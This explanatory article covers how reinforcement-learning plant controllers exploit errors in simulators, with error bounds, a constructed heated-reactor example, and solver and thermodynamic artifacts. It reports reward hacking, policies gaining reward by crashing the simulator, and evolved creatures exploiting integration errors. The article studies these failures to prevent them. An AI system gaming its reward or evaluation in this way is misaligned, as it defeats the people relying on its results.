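# How reinforcement-learning controllers exploit errors in plant simulators and surrogate models

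## What does it mean for a controller to exploit a plant simulator?

Chemical reactors, fermenters and factory heating networks, which engineers call plants, run under automatic control. A controller receives measurements of temperature, flow and concentration and adjusts valves, heaters and feed rates in response. Most plant controllers apply fixed rules that specialists have tuned by hand, but over the last decade researchers have also tried reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. Trial and error on a working plant is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so training usually takes place in a simulator, a computer model of the plant. No simulator matches its plant exactly, so training can produce a controller that scores well only because of an error in the simulator, then loses money or breaks a safety limit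 on the real plant. Researchers call this failure model exploitation.

### How training in a simulator works

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, introduce the method with a reactor whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. At regular intervals the controller reads the state and sets an action, such as a higher coolant flow. The reactor moves to a new state, and a number, the reward, scores the step. (Process engineers often write a cost to minimize instead, which is a reward with the sign changed.) The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Running a policy in a model produces a simulated trajectory, or rollout. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards,

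$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training runs many rollouts, estimates the average return of the current policy, and changes the weights of the network in the direction that raises it.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs only samples from the simulator, not its equations. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, see this as the real attraction of RL, because the simulator can be random or non-smooth, whereas conventional optimization needs explicit expressions for the uncertain dynamics. Needing only samples also means that training has no information about the plant beyond what the simulator supplies. The samples therefore can't distinguish a high return that the plant would also give from one that comes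 from a simulator error.

A constraint is a limit the process must respect regardless of profit, such as a maximum reactor temperature or a minimum product purity. The return doesn't include these limits by itself, so engineers either subtract a penalty from the reward when the process crosses a limit or require the process to stay within its limits with a stated probability. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) argue for the second approach in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, because a policy that respects a temperature limit only on average will often exceed it.

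They also explain why training cannot simply start on the plant. A new policy begins with random weights and would need a prohibitive amount of plant data before it controlled anything well. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller for the heating network of a research factory. The controller acts every 180 seconds and was trained on seven-day episodes. Running a thousand such episodes one after another on the real network would take about 19 years. Pan and colleagues describe the usual routine as training the policy in a simulator first, moving it to the plant, and letting it continue to adapt there.

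Model predictive control (MPC) is the main alternative to RL that also relies on a model. At every step, an MPC controller takes the latest measurements, uses the model to compute the lowest-cost sequence of future actions that respects the constraints, and applies only the first action. RL does its optimization during training, so on the plant the controller only has to evaluate the policy function. Mowbray and colleagues argue that there are reasons to choose RL over MPC even when a model is available, because RL copes better with uncertainty that has no convenient mathematical form and avoids solving an optimization problem online.

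### Why small errors matter at a limit

The most profitable way to run a plant is usually at one or more of its limits, as Skogestad said in a 2022 plenary lecture. A limit that the best operation touches is called an active constraint. *Systematic design of active constraint switching using selectors* gives the example of a product that sells at a high price, where profit is greatest at maximum production capacity. One simulated process in *ARRTOC* (2023) has its profit optimum where three active constraints meet. When the optimum is inside the limits, the profit curve around it is flat, so a slightly wrong setpoint loses almost no profit. At an active constraint, profit is still rising when the plant reaches the limit, and if the model predicts a temperature two degrees too low there, the plant runs two degrees or more past the limit. Operators can keep a margin, known as back-off, but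 it reduces profit for as long as it is in place. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* treats that loss as the quantity to minimize when engineers choose a control structure.

### A constructed example: the heated reactor

The following example is constructed, and no real reactor lies behind it. An input u heats a reactor, and profit rises with u. The plant temperature in kelvin is

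$$T = 300 + 10u$$

and the limit is 350 K, so the best safe input is u = 5. Operators have only ever run the reactor with u up to 3. An engineer fits a model to their data, and the model is exact over that range. Above it the model subtracts a term that the plant does not have:

$$\hat{T} = 300 + 10u - 0.5(u-3)^2 \quad \text{for } u > 3$$

| Input u | Plant temperature (K) | Model temperature (K) | Model error (K) |
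|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 3 | 330 | 330 | 0 |
| 4 | 340 | 339.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 350 | 348 | −2 |
| 5.25 | 352.5 | 350 (rounded) | −2.5 |

At u = 5 the model temperature is 2 K below the 350 K limit. Profit rises with u, so optimizing in the model raises u until the model temperature reaches the limit. This happens when u² − 26u + 109 = 0, whose relevant root is about 5.25. At this u the model predicts 5% more profit than at u = 5, but the plant reaches 352.5 K, which is 2.5 K above the limit.

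A well-trained RL policy whose reward was profit minus a heavy penalty for temperatures above 350 K would settle at the same input. Better training would not help, because u = 5.25 is the optimal input in the model. Checking the model against the operators' data would not help either, because the model has no error on that data.

The sign of the error determines what kind of harm follows. If the model added the term 0.5(u−3)² instead of subtracting it, optimization would give u of about 4.83. The plant would run safely at 348.3 K but lose a little over 3% of its profit.

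### Exploitation, mismatch, bad rewards and disturbances

Plant-model mismatch is any difference between what a model predicts and what the plant does, and every model has some. Exploitation is the narrower case in which a model error makes optimization in the model favour a policy that does worse on the plant than another policy it passed over. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition on this reversal, where one policy does better in the model but the other does better on the plant.

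Many mismatches between model and plant do not reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose the heated-reactor model were 2 K wrong for inputs between 1 and 2 and exact everywhere else. The error would be as large as the one at u = 5 in the table, but optimization would still give u = 5 because temperatures for those inputs do not come near the limit. If the model instead overstated profit by a tenth at every input, every predicted return would be wrong, but the policies would stay in the same order.

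So a close fit to data is weak evidence that a model ranks policies correctly. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested this on a vinyl acetate process, using a detailed model as the plant. They fitted two kinds of model to its data, one combining known mass balances with a neural network for the reaction rates and the other purely a neural network. Both kinds reproduced the measurements accurately. But the operating points that looked most profitable in the fitted models lost, in the worst cases, close to 30% of the plant's best profit for the combined model and over 50% for the pure network. The study used conventional steady-state optimization, and the true optimum touched no production limit, so the effect requires neither RL nor an active constraint.

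Read strictly, the definition also covers very small reversals. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained only in simulation, on the equations of a stirred-tank reactor. The paper says that differences between those equations and a real process may leave the policy suboptimal, and it proposes further training on process data. If the policy is suboptimal on the real process, some other policy would do better there, so the order of the two has reversed. The loss is probably modest in most such cases, and reversals are mainly a practical concern when they cost a lot of money or cross a limit.

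On the factory heating network studied by Lademann and colleagues, the RL controller was cheaper than the existing rules in simulation but more expensive in reality. In the simulator, it ran the network at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rules. On the real network it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply temperature deviated from its target by 3.5 K against 1.1 K. The real comparison lasted three days and the two runs began from different starting conditions, so the small difference in cost could be chance; the temperature difference is harder to dismiss. Even so, the trial does not isolate a particular simulator error that the controller exploited during training, and without that link the reversal is only circumstantial evidence of exploitation.

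A badly written reward can produce similar behaviour even when the model is perfect. If the engineer of the heated reactor forgot to penalize high temperatures, training would push u as far as the heater allowed, even if the model predicted the temperature correctly. RL researchers call this reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by comparing two models under one reward, and reward hacking by comparing two rewards in one model. To tell them apart, one can score the policy on the plant with the reward used in training. If it scores below a rival policy that did worse in the simulator, that suggests a fault in the model. If it scores well while the plant is in a condition that nobody wanted, that suggests a fault in the reward. Both faults can be present at once. The RL controller in the heating network ignored swings in the electricity price, both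 in simulation and in the factory, and Lademann and colleagues attributed this mainly to missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and the discount factor.

A model can include random disturbances and still be accurate. In the reactor that Bloor and colleagues use, high coolant flow lowers the temperature with 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10%. A policy trained with those odds sees the temperature fail to drop about 10% of the times it uses high flow, so its return already accounts for those failures. Exploitation becomes possible if the real odds are, say, 60 to 40. Similarly, if the heated reactor's temperature varied by up to 2 K around 300 + 10u, training on an accurate model of that variation would lead to u = 4.8, which leaves exactly the back-off needed. Bloor and colleagues accordingly separate uncertainty within a known model structure, such as disturbances and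 uncertain parameters, from doubt about whether the structure is right.

### The kinds of model error

A model has wrong parameters when its equations have the correct form but a number in them, such as a heat-transfer coefficient, is off. It has missing physics when the equations leave out an effect that the plant has, such as a side reaction or friction. Extrapolation errors arise when a model fitted to one range of operation is used to predict behavior in another, as the heated-reactor model is above u = 3. Numerical artifacts arise when the solver's time steps are too long, for instance, and the computed solution departs from equations that may be right. Some simulators omit delays and actuator limits, so a simulated valve moves instantly to any position the policy commands, while the real one takes time and stops at fully open. A simulator that was once accurate can also go out of date.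 *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, treats this drift as a separate problem, since the machine changes with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while its simulator stays the same.

Engineers can often reduce parameter errors by calibration, adjusting the numbers until the model matches measurements. Calibration helps less when the model is missing physics. Dake and colleagues cite a condition from the optimization literature under which no parameter values can put the economic optimum of a structurally incomplete model in the right place. Lademann and colleagues report a possible symptom of missing physics. Their calibrated simulator came within 6% of the measured electrical energy and 5% of the gas energy over two days, but several parameters ended up at the edge of the range allowed in calibration,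 which they read as a sign of unresolved mismatch or measurement error.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of missing physics on a real laboratory cart that had to keep a pendulum upright, not on a process plant. They trained one policy on a detailed model and another on a simplified linear model without damping, and both succeeded in simulation. On the real cart, the policy from the simplified model lost the pendulum or ran off the track in three of five runs and shook continually in the other two. The policy from the detailed model kept the pendulum up and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

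The experiment shows that a policy failed to transfer to the cart. It does not show that the simplified model ranked the policies in the wrong order, because Xu and Tran did not report the better policy's score in that model. Studies that use a second model in place of the plant could miss this kind of failure. The policy that later failed on the cart did balance the pendulum in the detailed simulator when started near upright, and the main sign of trouble was that the cart swung slightly past its 0.2-metre limit.

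## Why does optimization seek out the places where a model is wrong?

Let J(π) stand for the average return of a policy π on the plant and Ĵ(π) for its average return in the model. A simple identity connects the two:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + [\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)]$$

Training maximizes the left side, either by finding a policy that works better on the plant or by finding one that the model overrates. If the bracket is nearly the same for every policy, the best policy in the model is also close to the best on the plant. But if it varies a lot, a search through thousands of policies tends to end on one with a large positive bracket, because a larger bracket raises the left side. The resulting optimism in predicted returns is called simulation optimization bias. The heated-reactor model, for example, overrates inputs from just above 5 to 5.25, and its optimum is at 5.25.

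### How one-step errors add up

Kearns and Singh proved the first general limit on the bracket in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown process with N states, counts what happens after each action, and builds a model from the counts. They needed to know how accurate the counts had to be. Their simulation lemma covers a model whose rewards and transition probabilities all lie within α of the true ones. Every policy's return in that model is within ε of its true return, provided that α is of the order of

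$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here T is the number of steps that matter under the discount factor, roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm, and G_max is the largest return possible over T steps. Doubling the horizon therefore requires probabilities at least four times as accurate. The guarantee holds for every policy at once, so it covers the one that training will pick.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the version now in common use. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the plant's one-step predictions, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two predictions give to any one event, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no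 overlap. Write h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Then

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le d\,h(h-1)$$

The error grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition adds error immediately and also leaves the simulated process in the wrong state for the steps that follow. An error in the reward has only the immediate effect, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rates it as much less serious.

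With d = 0.01 and h = 10 the bound is 0.9, out of a largest possible return of 10. With h = 100 it is 99 out of 100, which is no information at all. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof counts a fresh error of size d at every step, even after the simulated and real trajectories have already parted. They tracked instead the share of probability on which model and plant still agree, which is at least (1−d)^t after t steps, and obtained

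$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)d}$$

For d = 0.01 and h = 100, the bound is about 50. Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of processes that reaches it, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains require changing the objective used to fit the simulator.

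The step from misjudged returns to lost money is short. Call the plant's best policy π* and the model's best policy π̂. On the plant, the loss from using π̂ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy on the real plant, plus the amount by which it overestimates π̂. Together, these errors are at most twice the bound.

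The argument so far takes d to be the model's worst error anywhere, but an engineer can measure error only on the available data. The bound in Fan and Ramadge (2020), *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contains the average one-step error under the policy that collected the data, plus terms for how far the new policy departs from that one. All of these terms grow with the horizon, most with its square. A better fit reduces only the data term, and training increases the others whenever it moves the policy away from the operators' past behavior. In the heated reactor, the model's error on the data is zero, so all the harm comes from the new policy's departure from that behavior.

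### When two models rank policies differently

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a return can be, whereas exploitation depends only on the order of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* puts this formally: two models are exploitable, relative to a reward and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

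where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns in the two models. One of the two can be the plant itself.

The idea of model exploitation is older than the phrase. According to the same paper, researchers in the early 2010s wrote about "model bias" and "compounding error", terms they inherited from control theory. By 2018 some were describing policies as exploiting the regions where a learned model was uncertain, and the verb had been used this way at least once before, in 1996. "Model exploitation" became a set phrase after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Meanwhile, roboticists had been calling much the same failure the sim-to-real gap, and others called it planner overfitting.

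The paper's main theorem is that two models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the models are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Two models are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order, and a model is trivial on a set if it gives all the policies the same return. A policy can be written as a table of the probability of each action in each state. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose table differs from that one's by small enough changes.

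The proof compares the gradients of the return in the two models, which give the direction of policy change that raises each return fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some adjustment raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step along that adjustment and a small step against it then give two policies whose order by return is opposite in the two models. The only exception is when the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. But each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to all policies. The two models would then be equivalent, and the theorem assumes they are not. The heated reactor has continuous inputs, so the theorem does not cover it, but a similar conflict occurs there. Between u = 5 and u = 5.25, raising u raises the return in the model and lowers it on the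 plant.

Restricting training to sensible policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best one and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

This result does not hold for every set of controllers an engineer might use. A shortlist of a dozen hand-tuned controllers contains no open set, and neither does the set of controllers produced by adjusting three gains on a process with many states. For finite sets, the paper gives no general condition under which two models can rank policies differently without reversing any pair, and it leaves the question open. In its counterexample, every possible model ranks the three policies in the same order, so model error is harmless. Choosing from a shortlist in a simulator is therefore less risky than training a large neural network in it, though the simulator can still reverse a pair on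 the shortlist.

### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the paper turns to reversals that matter. Two models are ε-exploitable if one of them prefers π to π′ by more than ε while the other prefers π′ to π by more than ε. Adding these two gaps shows that at least one of the policies must have returns that differ by more than ε between the models. If the Lobel and Parr bound is no larger than ε, this is impossible. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds:

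$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

When ε = 1, meaning a reversal worth one step of the highest reward, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√d. This allows 11 steps for a one-step error of d = 0.01, about 33 for d = 0.001, and 101 for d = 0.0001. The simpler, stricter rule h < √(ε/d) gives the same guarantee.

The bound is exact in the worst case. Suppose a process earns 1 per step until a trip shuts it down permanently, and a valve has two settings. On the plant, setting A is harmless and setting B causes a trip with probability d at each step. The model has the two settings reversed. Training in this model would choose B, and the model's estimate of the return from either setting is off by the full bound.

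In the factory heating network of Lademann and colleagues, a training episode has 3,360 steps of three minutes each. If the effective horizon were that long and the tolerance were 1% of the largest possible return, d could be no more than about three in a million.

Heavy penalties for crossing limits protect the plant when the model is right, but they shorten the horizon further and make the guarantee almost worthless when the model is slightly wrong. The formula applies to rewards between 0 and 1, so rescaling a wider range of rewards shrinks the tolerance by the same factor. If profit runs from 0 to 1 per step and crossing a temperature limit carries a penalty of 100, a tolerated reversal of one unit of profit becomes ε = 1/101. At d = 0.01, the safe horizon then falls from 11 steps to 1.6.

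Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already argued for shorter horizons on statistical grounds. They scored policies with a fixed discount factor of 0.99 but let the planner use a smaller one inside the estimated model. With a planning discount of 0, only the policy that takes the best immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As the discount approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies in a problem with ten states and two actions can be optimal for some model. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from and more opportunity to fit noise in the data. Their bound on the loss has one term for short-sightedness, which shrinks as the planning discount rises, and one for model error, which grows with the planning discount and shrinks with more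 data.

They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated processes of that size, with models estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions. The planning discount with the smallest loss averaged at most about 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by three-fold cross-validation worked nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size.

These models were abstract tables of probabilities, and their errors came from small samples of random actions. Errors in a plant surrogate are often concentrated in conditions where the operators never ran the plant, so cross-validation on the operators' data would not expose them. A short horizon also has drawbacks on a plant with slow dynamics or daily price cycles. Training on short simulated rollouts that start from recorded plant states is a related remedy with a similar trade-off.

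### Plants with continuous states

Process simulators treat temperatures and concentrations as continuous quantities and predict a single next state unless someone adds noise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves its theorems for finite numbers of states and actions and leaves continuous processes to later work. Extending the theorems is more than a technical problem because, as Fan and Ramadge point out, the total variation distance d between two deterministic predictions is 1 as soon as they differ at all. If the plant reaches 350 K, a model that predicts 348 K has the same d as one that predicts 200 K. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε for both models, or two steps when ε = 1.

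Random disturbances make the distance d more informative. Fan and Ramadge prove the quadratic bound for continuous states with random transitions. The argument behind the safe horizon needs only a bound that holds for every policy, so the rule h < √(ε/d) still applies. Suppose disturbances scatter the next temperature with a standard deviation of 1 K in both plant and model, and their average next temperatures differ by 0.1 K. Then d is about 0.04 and the rule allows five steps. If the averages differ by 2 K, d is about 0.68 and the rule allows barely more than one step.

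A better measure accounts for how far apart the predictions are. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares it with total variation on a process that randomly adds or subtracts a constant c₁ while its model adds or subtracts c₂. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, so it shrinks as the constants get closer, while total variation stays at 1 unless the constants are equal.

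They then ask how a one-step error spreads. The Lipschitz constant K of a process is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the model's one-step error is never more than Δ, its error after n steps under a fixed sequence of actions is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

where K is the smaller of the plant's and the model's constants. The following figures apply this to a constructed case with a one-step temperature error of 0.1 K.

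| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.7 K | 1.1 K | 1.4 K |
| 33 | 1.0 K | 3.3 K | 8.0 K |
| 100 | 1.0 K | 10 K | 261 K |

Where K is below 1 the process forgets its errors, and the horizon stops mattering much. Where K is above 1 they grow exponentially.

Asadi and colleagues turn this into a bound on the return. If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance between states, and γK is below 1, the return is wrong by at most

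$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

They derive this bound for a process without a choice of actions, but a plant running under a fixed deterministic policy is such a process, so the bound can be applied to the closed loop. With γ = 0.97, K = 0.9, Δ = 0.1 K and a reward that changes by 0.01 per kelvin, the bound is about 0.25, against a largest possible return of about 33. Suppose two policies have closed loops that satisfy these conditions, and one has the higher return in the simulator while the other has the higher return in the plant. By the same reasoning as for the safe horizon, the difference in return cannot exceed 0.25 in both. This guarantee is useful even for a simulator whose total variation distance from the plant is 1.

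The guarantee weakens or disappears at an operating limit. If the reward falls by 1 for each kelvin above the maximum temperature, the bound rises to about 25 and rules out very little. A fixed penalty for crossing the limit makes the reward discontinuous, so K_R is infinite and there is no bound. The Lipschitz approach works best inside the operating range, away from active constraints.

Feedback can make K much smaller than Fan and Ramadge's bound on it. They multiply the plant's sensitivity to the action by the steepness of the policy, then add the plant's sensitivity to its state. This treats every reaction of the policy as though it made deviations worse. For example, if the next state is 1.05x + u, the policy u = −0.5x roughly halves any deviation at each step (K = 0.55). The sum is 1.55, however, and with that value the error bound fails for any γ above about 0.65. The sum is still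 a fair warning about policies that react steeply in the wrong direction.

They also infer that a shorter sampling interval reduces the error, because the state moves less between actions. That is true for a fixed γ, but an engineer who wants to keep the same look-ahead in hours must raise γ as the interval shrinks, and the two changes approximately cancel.

When K is far above 1, Fan and Ramadge expect little from any bound. When K is only slightly above 1, they can prove that a policy that does well on the plant also does well in the model. Protection against exploitation needs the converse, that a policy that does well in the model also does well on the plant, and this does not follow. They add that the return can change abruptly near the edge of stability, where a slight push makes a robot fall. The counterpart in a chemical plant is an exothermic reactor close to runaway, the point at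 which the reaction makes heat faster than the cooling removes it.

### How large are the reversals?

The inevitability theorem establishes only that a reversed pair exists, meaning two policies that the model ranks in the opposite order from the plant. The steps in its proof can be arbitrarily small, so the two policies may differ by a negligible amount in both the model and the plant. The version for near-optimal policies is also limited, because if every policy in the set is within ε of the plant's best, picking the wrong one reduces the return by at most ε. The reversed pair also need not include the policy that training settles on. A model can misrank two poor policies and still have the same best policy as the plant.

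The safe horizon describes the worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its bound with the actual reversals in small three-state examples at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. In one exploitable pair of models, the one-step error d was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In another, d was smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. So d alone is a poor guide to the damage.

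Those two pairs came from a computer search for exploitable models among random transition tables, so they don't show how often a reversal of that size occurs. The theorems above don't give that frequency for process plants either. The available evidence consists of measurements on particular processes, such as the profit losses that Dake and colleagues found on their simulated vinyl acetate plant.

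## Can numerical solvers and thermodynamic property calculations create false rewards?

Even with the right equations, a process simulator can introduce errors when it solves them step by step or calculates properties such as boiling points and densities. The size of these errors depends on temperature, pressure and flow, which the policy controls. The chemical examples below are hypothetical unless attributed to a named source.

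### Product from nothing

Suppose a tank holds 1 mol of substance A, which turns into B at a rate of k times the amount of A left, and the reward is the amount of B. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to advance this equation in time, assumes that the rate at the start of a time step holds until the end. Over a step of length h, the tank loses a fraction kh of its A. If kh = 1.5, one step removes 1.5 mol from a tank that held 1 mol, leaving −0.5 mol of A and 1.5 mol of B. Programmers often reset negative amounts to zero, which they call clipping. Clipping A to zero leaves 1.5 mol of B, which is 0.5 mol more than the reaction could produce.

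| Method (kh = 1.5) | A (mol) | B (mol) | Total (mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Explicit Euler, one step | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Explicit Euler, clipped | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clipped, then B rescaled to the original total | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit Euler, one step | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Explicit Euler, ten shorter steps | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

The rate constant k rises steeply with temperature, doubling between 350 K and 360 K for a reaction with an activation energy of 73 kJ/mol. If kh is 0.75 at 350 K, a policy that heats the tank by 10 K doubles its simulated yield from 0.75 to 1.5 mol, while the true yield rises from 0.53 to 0.78 mol. The true yield can never exceed 1 mol, but the simulated yield keeps growing with k. Training would therefore push the temperature to its upper limit, even if the heat cost more than the extra product was worth.

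Clipping also makes the error permanent, because B stays at 1.5 mol. Without clipping, the next step would start from −0.5 mol of A, the reaction would run backwards, and B would fall to 0.75 mol and then settle towards 1 mol. If the plant feeds in another mole of A before each step, the clipped simulator makes 1.5 mol of B from every mole of A throughout the episode.

More accurate methods reduce the problem without removing it. According to *Positivity-preserving methods for population models* (2021), most standard solvers conserve mass, but they can still produce negative amounts when the equations are stiff, meaning that they combine very fast and slow changes, as is typical of chemical kinetics. Even a small negative amount can cause a large error. In *A Patankar predictor-corrector approach for positivity-preserving time integration*, Nurkhametova, Gomillion and colleagues (2026) give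 the example of A and B reacting to form C, where a negative starting concentration can make the solution grow without limit in finite time.

### When crashing is cheaper than continuing

A solver sometimes fails to find any solution, and the training code then has to score the failed run. If each of 100 steps earns a reward of −1 and a crash ends the episode with a reward of −20, a policy that completes the run scores −100 and one that crashes immediately scores −20. Without discounting, crashing is better whenever more than 20 steps remain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the full run scores about −63, still far worse than an immediate crash, but with γ = 0.95 it scores −19.9, slightly better than the crash.

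*SMPL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a set of five simulated manufacturing processes for testing RL, closes this loophole by giving a failed run a reward no higher than the worst possible step reward multiplied by the maximum number of steps. In the example above, that means −100 or lower, so crashing never beats continuing. The rule removes the incentive to crash but doesn't guarantee that training avoids crashes. On the stirred-tank reactor, three of the seven algorithms that learned by interacting with the simulator scored exactly −1,000, the reward for failure, with no variation between runs. Since no policy could score lower, those failures reflect poor learning, not exploitation.

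Gao et al. (2023) use a different reward scheme in *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning*, where an RL agent assembles a flowsheet, the plan of a plant's equipment and streams, one unit at a time. The agent gets zero reward for an unfinished flowsheet that the simulator can solve, and a failed simulation ends the episode with a reward of −10 million euros. The agent therefore accumulates no penalties that it could escape by crashing the simulation early. Gao et al. also divide negative rewards by ten to encourage exploration. If that applies only to finished flowsheets, a design that loses more than 100 million euros a year scores worse than a crash.

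A failed run can also receive too high a reward. If the training code reads results without checking whether the solver converged, it may use numbers from an abandoned iteration, in which material and energy don't balance.

### Impossible purity and free compression

Simulators work out how a mixture splits between vapour and liquid from a property model that the user selects. The ideal model assumes that each component evaporates in proportion to its share of the liquid and its vapour pressure when pure. At 78 °C, pure ethanol has about 2.25 times the vapour pressure of water. In the ideal model the vapour above an ethanol-water mixture is therefore always richer in ethanol than the liquid, and a distillation column, which repeats evaporation and condensation over many stages, can reach any purity. The minimum number of ideal stages needed to go from 10 to 99 mol% ethanol is

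$$N = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\cdot\frac{0.90}{0.10}\right)}{\ln 2.25} \approx 8.4$$

An ideal model of an ethanol-water mixture neglects the effects of interactions between the two kinds of molecule. In nearly pure ethanol, these interactions make water evaporate about 2.5 times as readily as the model predicts, which is enough to make water the more volatile of the two. At atmospheric pressure, the vapour and liquid have the same composition at about 89 mol% ethanol (the azeotrope), and ordinary distillation can't get past this point with any number of stages. An agent rewarded for designing columns that produce 99% ethanol in the ideal model would settle on a cheap column that cannot reach that purity in reality. The material balance closes on every stage, so checking for created mass would not reveal the error.

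Purity thresholds increase the reward an agent can gain from such errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Synthesis*, Midgley (2020) trained an agent to design distillation sequences in the simulators COCO and ChemSep. The reward included revenue from a stream only if its simulated purity reached 95%, so an error in a property calculation that raises a stream's purity from 94.9% to 95.1% adds the stream's entire annual value to the reward.

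Process simulators commonly use cubic equations of state, which relate pressure, temperature and volume. At one temperature and pressure, such an equation can have three solutions for the volume. The largest is the vapour's, the smallest is the liquid's, and the middle one corresponds to no stable state. Propane vapour at 300 K and 10 bar takes up more than 20 times the volume of the liquid. The work needed for a small rise in pressure is proportional to volume, so code that picks the liquid solution for a vapour understates the compressor's power by the same factor. A policy that sets the compressor's inlet pressure would gain by moving to any pressure where the code makes this mistake.

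A flash calculation finds how much of a mixture is vapour and how much is liquid by searching for two phases in equilibrium. Two phases with identical composition and density always satisfy the equilibrium equations, so from a poor starting guess the solver can converge to this trivial solution and report a single phase where the real mixture would split. If the reward penalizes liquid droplets in a compressor feed, the penalty disappears wherever this happens, and the solver raises no error because it has converged.

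Correlations for properties and reaction rates are also prone to extrapolation errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that many of the equations in SMPL are empirical approximations that could be badly distorted outside their range, so they restrict actions and states to a relatively small region.

### Which exploits have researchers documented?

The clearest documented cases come from physics engines, the programs that simulate moving bodies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring candidates and varies them. This method differs from RL, but both favor whatever scores well in the simulator.

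Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures in a simulator that used an Euler method. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that integration errors accumulated and propelled them at unrealistic speeds. This is the closest documented counterpart of the tank at kh = 1.5. A later simulator for soft robots used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to be tiny, sank into the ground between steps, and drifted along on the upward force that the program applied to correct the overlap. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once because they created forces so large that the number overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded the force as zero.

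The nearest documented case to a property error is a search for new low-energy carbon structures, in which William Punch worked with physicists who had a well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, a case the model did not handle. After the physicists corrected the model, the search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues chose this and their other anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such exploits happen but not how often.

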